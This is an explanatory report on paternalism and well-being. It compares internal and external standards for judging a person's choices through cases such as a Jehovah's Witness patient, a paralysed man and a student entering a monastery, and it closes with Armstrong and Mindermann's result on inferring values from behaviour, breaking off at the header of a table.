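# Judging people's choices by their own values, and why observers apply values of their own

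## What it means to judge a choice by the chooser's own values

In ethics and in welfare economics, the branch of economics that studies how policies affect people's well-being, a person's choice can be bad for her in two senses. It can fail to serve what she herself cares about, or it can fall short of a standard she does not share, such as medical opinion, her society's customs or an onlooker's tastes. People who criticise a choice seldom say which sense they mean, and they tend to call the choice a mistake in either case. In this report, the chooser is the person whose choice is in question, and an observer is anyone who judges whether that choice is good for her. Observers include doctors, aid donors, officials, economists and relatives, and many of them can act on their judgments.

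### Two patients

In *Internal and External Paternalism* (2023), the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe compares two hospital cases. In one, a doctor gives blood products during an operation to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused them because the religion forbids transfusion. The doctor means well. He overrides the refusal because their society generally regards religious beliefs as mistaken, and by that standard the patient has misjudged what matters.

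The other patient, Mr R., is a forty-two-year-old father of three. A horse threw him in competition, and the fall shattered his top two vertebrae, paralysed him from the neck down and stopped his breathing. He will need a wheelchair and a portable ventilator for life. A few days later, when he is thinking clearly and his doctors have explained the prognosis, he tells his wife "we should let me go" and asks the staff to disconnect the ventilator. Two years earlier, he had imagined such an accident and told her that she and the children mattered most to him and that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern wants to refuse his request because she thinks trauma has cut him off from the values he has long lived by.

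Both the doctor and the intern would overrule a patient for the patient's good. The intern applies an internal standard, a test built from the chooser's own values, including those she would hold under better conditions. The doctor applies an external standard, which does not depend on any of those values.

That last clause widens the internal standard to include two kinds of values. The first are values the chooser has long held but has temporarily lost sight of. Ben-Moshe attributes these to her "true self", and the evidence for them usually lies in her past, as with Mr R.'s remark to his wife. The second are values she would reach with a fuller imagination or fewer contradictions. These belong to her "ideal self", and the evidence for them lies in the gaps in what she says now. Suppose Mr R. insisted on dying as soon as possible but also insisted that he most valued seeing his son marry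 next year. An observer would have a reason to doubt the request without relying on any values but his.

A patient might object that he resents unwanted treatment just as much when the doctor acts in the name of his better self as when she acts in the name of society. Ben-Moshe takes this objection seriously and responds by asking whether the chooser could come to accept the standard by deliberating from the values he has now. If he could, the observer is anticipating a conclusion that the chooser might have reached alone. If only a blow to the head or a sudden conversion would bring him to accept it, the standard is foreign to him in practice, even when the values in it are in some sense his.

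The weak point here is the word "could", because any observer can say that the patient would come round in time. Ben-Moshe limits such claims by saying that if Mr R. gets past the first shock, talks the matter over at length and still prefers to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really values. A person may also never have had settled values on the matter, or may have changed them. Ben-Moshe also warns that observers should keep asking whether they are projecting, that is, using their own values to fill in the patient's. He admits that readers who doubt that anyone has a true self will get less out of his account. They can still accept the more modest point that checking a decision against other things the same person says and wants differs from checking it against what somebody else wants.

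### The terms

A handful of other terms recur in these debates, and writers do not always use them alike.

- *Subjective welfare* is how well a life goes as fixed by the person's own attitudes, such as her desires, values or satisfaction. A woman who wants a quiet life in her village and has one does well by this measure, whatever her ambitious sister thinks.
- *Objective benefit* is what is good for a person whether or not she wants or values it. If knowledge is a good of this kind, a contented man who never learns anything is missing something.
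- *Revealed preference* is a ranking of options read off from what a person chooses. A shopper who takes tea when coffee costs the same reveals a preference for tea.
- *Informed preference* is what a person would want if she had the relevant facts and reasoned without error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* has the example of a young monk who began his training as a child and stays on because he has no conception of life as a cook or gardener outside. His informed preference might be to leave.
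- *Paternalism* is interfering with someone's choice, against or regardless of her will, for her own good. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, imagines a hiker who finds it too hard to quit smoking, and a friend who tosses his cigarettes into a mountain stream.
- *Means paternalism* corrects how someone pursues her goals, as when the law makes a driver who cares more about safety than convenience wear a seatbelt. *Ends paternalism* replaces the goals, as when the law does the same to a driver who knows the risks and would rather be comfortable.

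Economists adopted revealed preference because choices can be observed, while pleasure and pain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia entry recounts, are private and hard to measure. But a ranking built from the monk's choices puts the monastery first and takes no account of his ignorance. Informed preference corrects for that, but informed preferences can't be observed, so somebody has to estimate them.

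Grill distinguishes two ways to estimate what a patient who can no longer speak for herself would choose. An observer can ask what this patient would have chosen, going by her earlier decisions and behaviour, or what a rational and informed person would choose in her circumstances, regardless of her particular character. Only the first question applies an internal standard. The second can easily be mistaken for the first, because observers are tempted to assume that any rational person would want what they themselves want.

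The distinction between means and ends is also different from the distinction between internal and external standards. The intern questions what Mr R. now wants, not how he pursues it, so hers is ends paternalism, but she judges him by his own standard. Defenders of means paternalism usually argue that it respects what a person really values, and Ben-Moshe observes that the intern can make the same defence. He suggests treating means paternalism as the special case in which a person's present values and her true values coincide. This is tidy, but it leaves out the safeguard that an observer who corrects only the means can check the goal by asking the chooser. The intern cannot check hers that way, because Mr R. has already told her she is wrong.

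### What is good, who knows it, and who may act

People arguing about a choice often fail to separate three questions: what is good for the chooser, who is best placed to know it, and who may act on it. Knowing that the observer and the chooser have different values is not enough to answer any of them.

In the case of the Jehovah's Witness, the doctor ranks survival first and the patient ranks obedience to God first. Philosophers dispute whether what is good for people depends on what they value. If it does, each may be right about his own life. If some things are good for people whatever they value, at least one of the two is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't indicate which.

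Knowledge is a separate matter from values. The doctor knows more about blood loss, while the patient knows more about what it would be like to go on living after breaking God's law. Grill points out that even someone whose good consists entirely in what she finds good can fail to secure it, because she may agree that forced treatment would do her more good than harm and still refuse it out of fear, or she may be mistaken about which means will serve her ends. Conversely, a person may hold a poor theory of the good life and still know better than any official which good things are within her reach.

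Even if the transfusion would be good for the patient, and the doctor knows this when the patient does not, it does not follow that the doctor may give it. Grill argues that an observer can justify forcing an end on someone who does not endorse it only if the end is good for her whatever she thinks and interfering with people for their own good is acceptable. Plenty of people believe that some things are objectively good but reject the interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry likewise notes that a person can consistently hold a highly élitist view of well-being and support a strict ban on paternalism. A relative who thinks Mr R. is wrong can still argue with him without interfering with his choice in the relevant sense.

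Judges have ruled on who may act in cases close to the one Ben-Moshe imagines. In *Malette v. Shulman* (1990), the Ontario Court of Appeal held a doctor liable for battery for transfusing an unconscious woman who carried a card declaring her a Jehovah's Witness and refusing blood. She received $20,000 in damages for mental distress.

*Case of Pindo Mulla v. Spain* (2024), before the European Court of Human Rights, concerned a Jehovah's Witness who wanted to recover and accepted every treatment except blood. She was still given transfusions during emergency surgery. According to the Court's summary, *Judgment concerning Spain* (2024), a duty judge had authorised all treatment without essential information about her written refusals. Nobody told her or anyone connected with her about the decision, so they could not correct it. The Court found a violation of her right to respect for private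 life, read in the light of her freedom of religion.

Neither court had to decide whether a transfusion was good for the patient. The European judges held that competent adults are free to refuse even life-saving treatment, provided that the refusal is clear, specific and unambiguous and represents their current position. That last condition is a problem for the intern's plan, which relies on something Mr R. said two years before. But the Court distinguished cases about withdrawing life support from the one before it, so its ruling does not decide Mr R.'s.

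### Mill's two reasons for leaving people alone

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin separates that case into two arguments.

One reason is that each person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and has by far the strongest interest in how her life goes. Society has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false and, even when true, may not fit her case. So Mill thought that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it probably interferes wrongly. He did allow interference when a person acts in ignorance. If a man is about to step on to a bridge that others know to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, they may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, and he is an adult in his right mind,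 they should tell him so and let him decide, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the danger.

Fellow utilitarians attacked this argument at once. Dworkin cites Fitzjames Stephen, who complained that nobody had proved that most adults know and pursue their interests so well that compulsion can never help them. H. L. A. Hart later remarked that Mill had given the average person the psychology of a middle-aged man with fairly fixed desires. Mill, writing about government intervention more generally, admitted large exceptions. He accepted that the people who most need education may feel the least need for it, and that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgement lapses when she makes an irrevocable decision about a distant future she has not yet experienced.

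This last exception applies to both Mr R.'s promise never to prefer death and his request to die. He made the promise before he knew anything about paralysis, and he makes the request after a few days of it, when he could not take it back. Mill's argument from knowledge therefore gives only weak support to either.

The philosopher Jonathan Riley reads Mill's claim more narrowly, as saying that a competent person is the best judge of her own good *as she conceives it*, provided she has whatever relevant information is publicly available. This version is easier to defend but implies less, since it concerns only who can best apply the person's own standard. An observer who thinks her whole conception of her good is mistaken can accept it without giving up that view.

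Mill's other argument is that choosing for oneself is part of a good life, so a person's way of arranging her life is best simply because it is her own, whether or not she is the better judge. On Dworkin's reading, coercing her for her own good denies her standing as an independent agent, however strong the evidence that she chooses badly.

Mill's position is awkward in a way his admirers tend to overlook, because some people would gladly let a priest or a spouse decide for them. If choosing for oneself is good for them too, it is an objective benefit, and Mill is using a value of his own to protect people from other people's values. Grill finds a "perfectionist streak" in Mill because he treats individuality and self-development as basic parts of well-being. Mill was prepared to act on this view in at least one case, since he thought the law should not let a man sell himself into slavery.

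Mill also wrote that people's opinions about how others should behave rest on a feeling that everybody ought to act as they would like, though nobody admits to using his own liking as the standard. Grill describes one way this can happen without anyone noticing. An observer sees a choice with terrible consequences and concludes that the chooser cannot have made it voluntarily. If he keeps that conclusion whatever he learns about her state of mind, he is applying his own idea of what is reasonable.

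### What different kinds of evidence can show

Mill offered his remark about observers as worldly wisdom, without data. Psychologists can test it, but other parts of the problem require other methods.

Whether anything can be good for a person who would never value it is a question for philosophical argument. Examples and counterexamples show what a theory implies, but no count of opinions could prove one true. Mathematical proofs can establish how much any observer, however clever, could infer about a person's values from her choices, but only under the proofs' assumptions. The dispute in welfare economics over nudging, which means arranging options so that people tend to pick what is better for them, tests whether officials can apply a standard based on each person's own values to large numbers of people at once.

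Experimenters can explain an apparent error to choosers and ask whether they want to choose again. If someone does, that is a fairly good sign that her first choice was a mistake by her own standards, unless she was only being agreeable. Other experimenters give one person power over another's options and record which options she removes. This shows which standard she uses, but not whether she is entitled to use it. Other experiments describe a stranger with conflicting inclinations and ask people which one reflects the stranger's real self. If people's answers follow their own values, the intern has reason to be less sure about Mr R.

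Surveys that compare outsiders' assumptions with people's own answers can show that outsiders have misjudged those people's subjective welfare. The answers won't settle the matter for anyone who thinks some things are good for people regardless of their own views, or who suspects that the people surveyed have learned to want only what they can get. Fieldwork and case studies among disabled people, women living under unequal customs, and members of religious minorities can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss. However, these studies usually cover few people, and readers depend on the account of an observer who also has values.

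## Philosophical arguments: does what is good for a person depend on what she values?

A doctor who transfuses a Jehovah's Witness against the patient's wishes assumes that survival is good for the patient, whatever the patient thinks of it. Philosophers who hold subjective theories of well-being reject this assumption. They think that what is good for someone depends in the end on her own attitudes, so an observer who sets those attitudes aside is no longer judging what is good for her. Objectivists reply that some things benefit people who neither want nor value them. If they are right, an observer can judge a choice perfectly by the chooser's own values and still be wrong about what is good for her.

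Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, gives a definition that covers most subjective views. A theory is subjective if it implies that a thing is good in itself for a person just when she has a certain favourable attitude towards it, or when the thing itself involves such an attitude. Wanting, liking and valuing are all favourable attitudes, and theorists differ over which matters. The second half of the definition is meant to cover happiness. A woman may be happy about her job without thinking about her own happiness, but being happy about a job itself involves a favourable attitude.

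The definition concerns only what is good in itself. Subjectivists can agree that health, friendship and knowledge improve most lives, because most people want these things or enjoy what they bring. The dispute is about whether one of these things is good for the unusual person who has it but gets nothing from it that she cares about.

### From what people want to what they would want

The simplest subjective theory is that a person does well when she gets what she actually wants. On this theory, an observer can easily judge a choice by finding out what the chooser wants and seeing whether the choice gets it for her.

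But people often want things that turn out to do them no good. Heathwood imagines a diner who wants to eat some food without knowing that it will set off a severe allergic reaction. Defenders of actual desires can answer this case better than critics usually allow. Eating the food frustrates many of the diner's other desires, such as to avoid pain and to play golf, so the theory already implies that the meal is bad for him on the whole. It implies only that eating the food he wanted was good taken alone, which Heathwood finds believable. The answer works less well when a person lacks a desire because he has never come across the thing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple if he tasted it but now has no desire to. An observer who goes only by Sobel's present desires has no reason to offer him any.

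In other cases, the theory seems to count too many things as good for a person. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger later does, but Parfit never learns of it. If getting what one wants is always good for one, the recovery improves Parfit's life, which he thought implausible. Some philosophers respond by counting only desires about one's own life, but this implies that a fan gains nothing when her team wins, which is also hard to believe.

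Desires also change. Heathwood describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. R. M. Hare proposed counting a desire only if it is about the time at which the person has it. By that rule, the skydiver need not jump, and Mr R.'s old promise never to prefer death does not count. But the rule also excludes later regrets, even if the skydiver spends years wishing he had jumped.

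Most subjectivists now appeal to a person's informed preferences rather than her actual desires, and they often add that she must picture the facts vividly as well as know them. This test gives the right answer in the case of the allergic diner and the pineapple, but Railton (1986) noticed in *Moral Realism* that it has an odd consequence. A fully informed person would want no more information for herself because she would already have it all, so the test wrongly implies that more information would be of no use to her actual, less informed self.

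Railton therefore treats the informed person as an adviser. For an actual person, A, he imagines A+, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and no faults in his reasoning about means. The observer should ask what A+ would want A to seek if A+ were to find himself in A's actual circumstances. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable abroad and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is homesick and also dehydrated. He cannot detect the dehydration by introspection, and milk would make it worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would probably want Lonnie to drink clear liquids instead, even after taking into account how distasteful Lonnie finds them.

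In Railton's account, water is good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, not because the adviser thinks so. The adviser picks out which facts matter, and the observer can check them. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, and Railton explains the difference by how well each man's wants matched his interests.

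Imaginary advisers become less credible as the decision gets larger. To compare whole lives, an adviser would need to know what each is like from the inside, and some experiences rule out others. Sobel gives the example of a first kiss. An adviser who has already kissed many people can no longer find out what a kiss is like for someone who has never kissed anyone. Railton concedes that giving a person so much knowledge may change the desires the observer hoped to measure. The philosopher Connie Rosati raises a related objection, which Norlin (1995) reports in a review of her *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. She argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who knows what every possible life is like may no longer share the chooser's concerns, and then she needs some reason to trust his advice.

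### Satisfaction and values

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), L. W. Sumner held that a life goes well for a person when she finds it satisfying, provided that her satisfaction is authentic. To be authentic, it has to be informed, and she has to judge her life from her own outlook rather than one others have drilled into her. An observer using this test asks whether she would still be satisfied if she learned the particular things she does not know about her life. He doesn't need to guess what she would want if she knew everything. Sumner let her decide how much those things should matter, because he thought that a theorist who demanded more would be dictating to her.

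Suppose a man deceives his wife for twenty years, and when she finds out, she says they were happy years all the same. On Sumner's theory the years were good for her, but they would have been worthless for another wife in the same position who judged them worthless. Greg Bognar's *Authentic Happiness* (2010) argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Sumner's requirement that a person's outlook be her own makes the theory less subjective, because somebody has to judge whether an upbringing trained a woman into contentment or simply taught her something.

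On Valerie Tiberius's theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she fulfils her values over time. A value is something that she is drawn to, has feelings about and judges worth having in her life, and these attitudes are fairly stable. In *Five quick questions for philosopher Valerie Tiberius*, Tiberius told the University of Minnesota Alumni Association that fulfilling one's values means living up to one's own standards of success, which vary between people and can shift. The values must also be appropriate, or "emotionally, motivationally, and cognitively suited to a person", as quoted in *A psychological-enriched version of Tiberius' value-fulfillment theory of wellbeing* (Fabian, 2023). Someone who becomes a surgeon because he thinks he ought to value surgery, and who dreads every working day, has a value that does not suit him.

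On this theory, an observer can criticise a person's choices, but only by appealing to that person's own values. *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, gives the example of an obsession with money or fame, which may prevent a person from fulfilling the other things she values. She may also fail to value her health, although everything she values depends on it. The same review notes a drawback of judging only by a person's own values: under certain conditions, a slave's life could go well for him. In a newer handbook chapter, which the University of Kansas describes in *New philosophical theory of personal well-being introduced in latest 'Oxford Handbook'*, Jason Raibley and Tiberius put more weight on people realising their values through their own agency. That may help with this problem, since a slave has little room for agency.

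Dale Dorsey also bases well-being on what people value, but he is stricter about consistency. In *Subjectivism without Desire* (2012) he proposed that what is good for a person is what she would judge to be good for her if those judgments were coherent and complete. An observer would look for contradictions in what she says and ask how she would resolve them, much as Ben-Moshe does with a patient who wants both to die now and to see his son marry.

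These theories fit newborn babies badly, since babies like and dislike things long before they have values or judge their lives. *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) relies on a simpler attitude, holding that whatever a person takes pleasure in is good for her and whatever she takes displeasure in is bad for her. Another difficulty is that if only fulfilment counts, a person could improve her life by acquiring values that are easy to fulfil. Shogenji's *Reshaping Values for Your Own Good* (2025) outlines a theory meant to give people objective guidance about their well-being while grounding it in their own attitudes.

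### Can something be good for a person it leaves cold?

Most subjectivists rely on an intuition that Railton stated in another paper, *Facts and Values* (1986), which Heathwood quotes. Railton wrote that what is valuable for a person must connect with what he would find compelling or attractive, "at least if he were rational and aware". Any other view, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good".

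An objectivist may complain that this only restates subjectivism, so Heathwood offers a case. Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life. He therefore works through an entomology textbook and learns a vast amount about insects. The knowledge doesn't interest him and he has no use for it, and neither will ever change. Heathwood expects most people to judge that Henry is no better off. An objectivist could drop knowledge from the list of goods, but Heathwood can make the same argument about any good that doesn't itself involve a favourable attitude. For example, he imagines a woman who moves to a state with fewer laws because she read that freedom is good, and who gets nothing from it.

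The trick is less decisive than it looks, because intuitions vary with the example. Insect facts are among the least impressive kinds of knowledge. Thomas Nagel imagined an intelligent man reduced by a brain injury to the condition of a contented infant, with a custodian who satisfies his remaining desires. Nagel thought most people would regard this as a severe misfortune for the man himself, even though he doesn't mind it. A subjectivist can appeal to what the man wanted before the injury, but she has to explain why past wishes count here and not in the skydiver's case.

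Railton's qualification about being rational and aware also weakens the intuition. A woman with severe depression may feel nothing for her children. Hardly anyone concludes that her children have stopped being good for her, and a subjectivist needn't either, because the woman would care about them if she were well. But this ties her good to how she *would* feel, which she may never actually feel. Alwood (2023) argues in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being* that every theory must allow people to be alienated from their own well-being. Heathwood concedes this about informed desires, since what a person would want under ideal conditions might bore or even repel her as she is.

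Sobel replies that people hardly feel alienated from a good merely because they did not know they would like it. Parents urge children to try a food because they might enjoy it, and travellers ask locals where to eat. This is a good answer for food, but it is less reassuring when the ideal adviser recommends a career or a faith that the chooser finds repugnant.

Fanciullo notes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare* that many philosophers accept Railton's sentence but disagree about what it requires. It requires only some connection between a person's good and her attitudes. The connection could be that her attitudes make things good for her, or just that she is able to respond to things that are already good. Alwood argues that a sophisticated objectivist can accept a requirement of this kind.

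### Objective lists and the man who counts grass

Parfit's sample list of goods in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) included moral goodness, rational activity, developing one's abilities, having children and being a good parent, knowledge, and awareness of true beauty. An observer with such a list can assess a person's life by how much of each good it contains, without asking whether the person cares about these goods.

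Martha Nussbaum's list, by contrast, consists of ten central capabilities, which are real opportunities to do and be certain things, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play. She presents it as an account of what a just society owes its members, not as a complete theory of the good life. She generally wants governments to secure these opportunities and let people decide whether to use them. People may choose to fast when they have plenty of food, for example, or to be celibate when they are free to have sex. An observer who uses her list mainly checks whether the person had a real alternative.

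In *Happiness*, Badhwar rejects Sumner's argument that no objective standard of well-being can work. Sumner argued that such a standard is circular if it requires a life to be truly good for the person, and that it measures something other than well-being if it requires the life to be moral or excellent.

The example that objectivists most often use against subjectivists comes from John Rawls. He imagined an intelligent man who can earn his living by solving hard mathematical problems, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. If a person's good depends on his own attitudes, this man may be living very well. Heathwood reports that objectivists argue he is not, on the evidence that few people would want such a life for their own child. That evidence carries limited weight, because parents tend to want for their children what the parents themselves value.

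Rawls would first look for another explanation, such as that the man counts grass to avoid human company. If there were none, he accepted that counting grass was the man's good. Heathwood adds that one can accept this without thinking the life moral or excellent. Railton takes a similar view of ends that most people find repulsive. He would rather call a cruel desire immoral and a philistine one aesthetically worthless than insist that neither could be part of anyone's good. He warns that some people may be so constituted that they need unappetising things to flourish. Tiberius's theory also implies that the grass-counter may live well, unless the counting interferes with other things he values.

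James Griffin thinks that these replies rest on a mistaken picture of desire. In *Contra el modelo del gusto* ("Against the Taste Model"), he contrasts two accounts of how desires and values are linked. On the *taste model*, objects become valuable because people happen to desire them. On the *perception model*, a person desires something because she recognises that it is worth having. Preferring milk to tea fits the taste model, while coming to want friends because one has seen what friendship offers fits the perception model. Griffin observes that many philosophers, including Kant and Rawls, reject the taste model for morality but keep it for a person's own good.

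He argues that it fails there too. Actual desires cannot settle what is good for people, because people sometimes get what they want and end up worse off. So the theorist counts only rational desires and must say what makes them rational. Richard Brandt required only that a person still have the desire after considering the facts and reasoning logically. Griffin imagines a man who always wants to be the centre of attention. The man knows that this offends people, has contemplated such facts through fifteen years of psychoanalysis, makes no logical error, and still wants it. Griffin finds it hard to accept that satisfying this desire must make the man's life better, apart from sparing him some frustration. To exclude it, the theorist must require that the person properly appreciate what he desires. But then the appreciation settles what is valuable, and the desire hardly matters.

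Griffin says the same about the grass-counter, but his grass-counter admits that the counting is terribly boring, while Rawls's enjoys it. Griffin's man is therefore much easier to pity, and his life would not count as good under a theory based on pleasure or satisfaction either.

Griffin's more ambitious claim is that to see something as valuable, a person must see it as an instance of something that any normal human being could recognise as valuable. Merely wanting to walk home without stepping on the lines in the pavement does not meet this condition, but the walk may be fun, and any normal human being could recognise fun as valuable. An observer baffled by another person's choice should therefore look for a familiar value behind it, such as calm or company, before doubting the choice. The risk is that observers readily treat themselves as the standard for a normal human being. Griffin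 does not fully accept the perception model, and he leaves open the possibility that neither desire nor value comes first.

Wall and Sobel (2025), in *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, draw a distinction between subjective and objective theories that resembles Griffin's. Theirs depends on the role a theory gives to "warrantless" attitudes, meaning likings that nothing about the object merits, such as a preference for one flavour of ice cream over another. The more a theory lets such attitudes make things good for people, the more subjective it is.

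Sobel and Wall favour a hybrid theory, but not the usual one. On the usual theory, as Heathwood describes it, a person benefits only from wanting or enjoying things that also have worth of their own, so the grass-counter probably doesn't benefit. Sobel and Wall call their hybrid robust because neither kind of value is subordinate to the other. They can therefore count the man's pleasure as good for him and still regret the rest of his life. In *Hybrid Goods* (2025) they use his case and friendship to examine how the two kinds of value can combine in a single good.

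### A student enters a monastery

Marta is twenty and the best mathematics student her university has had in years. After four terms she leaves to become a nun in an enclosed monastery, where she has twice stayed as a guest. She wants above all to serve God. She still enjoys mathematics but no longer thinks it important. She will be content in the monastery for the rest of her life. If she had stayed at university, she would have come to love research more than anything the monastery gives her, but she will never find this out.

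| Theory | What the observer asks | Likely verdict on Marta's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Actual desires | Does she get what she most wants? | Good for her |
| Informed desires | Would she still want it if she knew both lives? | A mistake, if knowing research would change her mind |
| Railton's adviser | What would Marta-Plus want for Marta as she is now? | Perhaps finish the degree first and then decide |
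| Sumner | Is she content, on her own terms, and would the truth change that? | Good for her, unless she would mind what she had missed |
| Tiberius | Can she fulfil her values together, over time? | Good for her, if the monastery has room for the other things she values |
| Dorsey | What would she judge good for her if her judgments were coherent and complete? | Good for her, if that judgment still favours prayer |
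| Parfit's sample list | How much knowledge, beauty and so on does she gain or lose? | A real loss, perhaps with gains elsewhere |
| Nussbaum | Could she have stayed, and can she leave? | No objection if both answers are yes |
| Usual hybrid | Does she care about the life, and is it worth caring about? | Good for her, if devotion has worth of its own |

Subjectivist theories differ among themselves about the monastery, and so do objectivist ones. Informed desires and Parfit's list both count against it, while actual desires and Nussbaum's capabilities do not. An objectivist verdict also depends heavily on what the list includes. Parfit's sample omitted religion, but the legal philosopher John Finnis included it among the basic goods in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). By his list, Marta gains something that her tutor may not notice.

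Suppose instead that Marta would never have come to love research, however long she stayed. Then the informed-desire argument against her choice no longer applies, and the other subjective theories give no grounds for criticizing it either. Someone with a list like Parfit's can still say that she has lost something by letting her gift go to waste, although neither she nor any better-informed version of her would ever miss it. The two camps disagree about whether that is a loss *to her*, and facts about Marta cannot settle that disagreement.

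Her faith complicates even the simplest theory, which looks only at her actual desires. She wants most of all to serve God, and if there is no God, she never does, however content she feels. So an atheist who applies this theory may conclude that her life is going badly, while a believer may conclude that it is going well.

### Who decides which corrections count?

David Enoch, in *Why Idealize?* (2005), argued that subjectivists have no good reason to correct people's desires. In his analogy, as Sobel recounts it, a man changes the battery in his watch because the watch can show the wrong time. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a new battery would be pointless. Likewise, if a person's desires make things good for her, they cannot be wrong about what is good for her. Enoch suspected that subjectivists correct desires to avoid conclusions they find unacceptable, which would mean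 that they already have some other idea of what is good for people.

Sobel's reply begins with an example about ice cream. To find out which flavour a person likes best, a tester will have her cleanse her palate between tastes, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order. The tester can do all this without any view about which flavour ought to win. The precautions give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour, and Sobel thinks informed-desire theorists want the same for larger choices. A person who wants something because she falsely imagines what it is like does not, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. Enoch was not persuaded, and he responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

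Sobel is more convincing where the correction concerns what an option would be like, but theorists have proposed many other corrections. *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, mentions vivid imagination, negotiation between representatives of different perspectives, and the removal of "biases", among others. An ice-cream tester knows what a clean palate is, but nobody has an equally neutral way to say which of Marta's dispositions are biases. Her tutor might name fear of failure and awe of the abbess, while the abbess might name ambition. Heathwood calls the extreme version of this "closet objectivism", in which the theorist builds the right desires into the definition of an ideally informed person. He insists that the theorist describe the ideal conditions in value-neutral terms. An observer who thinks that a fully rational Marta would obviously want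 to develop her talents has broken that rule, probably without noticing.

An observer who keeps to value-neutral terms still has a practical problem, because he has to supply the facts himself. A believer will imagine a fully informed Marta who knows that God exists, and an atheist will imagine one who knows that God does not exist. Both can follow Railton's instructions honestly and give her opposite advice. Railton could answer that one of them is wrong about the facts, and so wrong about Marta's good. This defends his theory, but it gives neither observer a way to find out whether he is the one who is wrong.

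Dorsey argues that subjectivism requires idealised attitudes, but that most subjectivists idealise them in the wrong way. His own test of coherence relies less on outside facts, so it leaves observers fewer chances, though still some, to bring in their own convictions. For example, if Marta says both that only God matters and that wasting a gift is a sin, someone has to work out which judgment she would give up, and the tutor and the abbess are unlikely to agree.

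### A rule for officials

Officials have to act before philosophers settle these questions. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Tiberius propose a rule for them called pragmatic subjectivism. Where a government may legitimately try to improve people's well-being, it should promote what those people themselves see as good for them, which could be pleasure for a hedonist or excellence for a follower of Aristotle. They base the rule on respect for persons and do not offer it as a theory of well-being. It applies even to an official who is certain that Parfit's list is correct.

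In a talk at the Australian National University, *Happy immoralists and satisfied loners*, Tiberius suggested that subjectivists and objectivists view well-being from different perspectives, which serve different practical interests. This suggestion fits some disputes. A parent deciding what to encourage in a small child may need some idea of what is worth valuing, because the child has few settled values yet. An official dealing with adults can more easily do without such an idea.

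An objectivist could accept all this as a limit on officials but still object to it as a guide to spending. She may agree that nobody should stop the grass-counter from counting, yet see no reason to maintain lawns for him with public money. Respect for persons is a clearer reason for leaving him alone than for paying for his project.

Haybron and Tiberius also want policy to follow people's values about their own well-being rather than their mere preferences, so an official would have to tell the two apart. He could not call Marta's departure a mistake just because she gave up mathematics, nor could he treat it as proof of what she values, since a student might leave for a monastery out of devotion, after a bad term, or to get away from her tutor.

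## Proofs and arguments about interpretation: what choices alone reveal about values

An official who wants to promote what Marta values has to find out why she left university. He can't work this out from her choices alone, even if he knows what she would choose in every situation. Work in computer science shows that any set of values can be made to fit everything a person does, unless the observer also assumes something about how their values lead to their choices.

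### An agent with two buttons

Stuart Armstrong, a former researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, gives a small example in his essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*. An agent called H can press button 0 or button 1. It presses button 0 repeatedly until an outsider presses a third button, X, which makes it switch to button 1. Each further press of X makes H switch again. After a large number of turns, H shuts off. This is H's whole program, so an observer who knows it knows everything about how H will behave.

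Armstrong describes three goals that H might have. H may want to press button 0 as often as possible, in which case X overrides its wishes, as coercive brain surgery would override a person's. It may want to press button 1 as often as possible, in which case X frees it, as release from annoying social obligations would free a person. Or X may change which button H enjoys pressing, so that H always does what it wants. All three goals fit every press, but an outsider who wished H well would need to know which one H had. If H wants to press button 0, the outsider should leave X alone. If it wants to press button 1, he should press X once, immediately. If its wants change with X, he needn't do anything.

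Some readers objected that H is too simple to want anything. One said that even a thermostat is more complex. Another described a pen whose tip retracts when he presses a button, and asked what the pen's values were. Armstrong replied that H was an example, not a proof, and that many of people's unexamined values behave in much the same way.

The case of Mr R. supports him. Before his accident, Mr R. said he would never prefer death, and a few days after it, he asked to die. The intern thinks that the trauma overrode Mr R.'s values, but both statements would also fit if it had released him from a promise he had made mainly to comfort his wife, or if it had changed what he valued.

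### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turned the point into a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which researchers try to infer a person's goals from her behaviour so that a machine can help her achieve them. These researchers usually assumed that people choose what best serves their goals, apart from random slips. But people also make systematic errors, so the observer has to work out both what a person wants and how well she pursues it.

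In the theorem, a *reward function*, R, scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1 according to the person's own values. A *policy*, π, specifies what she does in every situation. A *planner*, p, is whatever turns her rewards into her policy, including her reasoning, biases and weaknesses. In symbols, p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows a person's policy π completely, so he can already predict everything the person will do. He wants to work back from π to the planner p and the reward function R behind it, but this is like trying to identify two numbers knowing only that they add up to ten. For any R he proposes, some planner turns it into π. The one-line proof is to define a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given.

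The hiker whose friend threw away his cigarettes smokes every day and says he wishes he could stop. At least five accounts fit everything he does.

| What he wants | How he gets from wants to actions |
|---|---|
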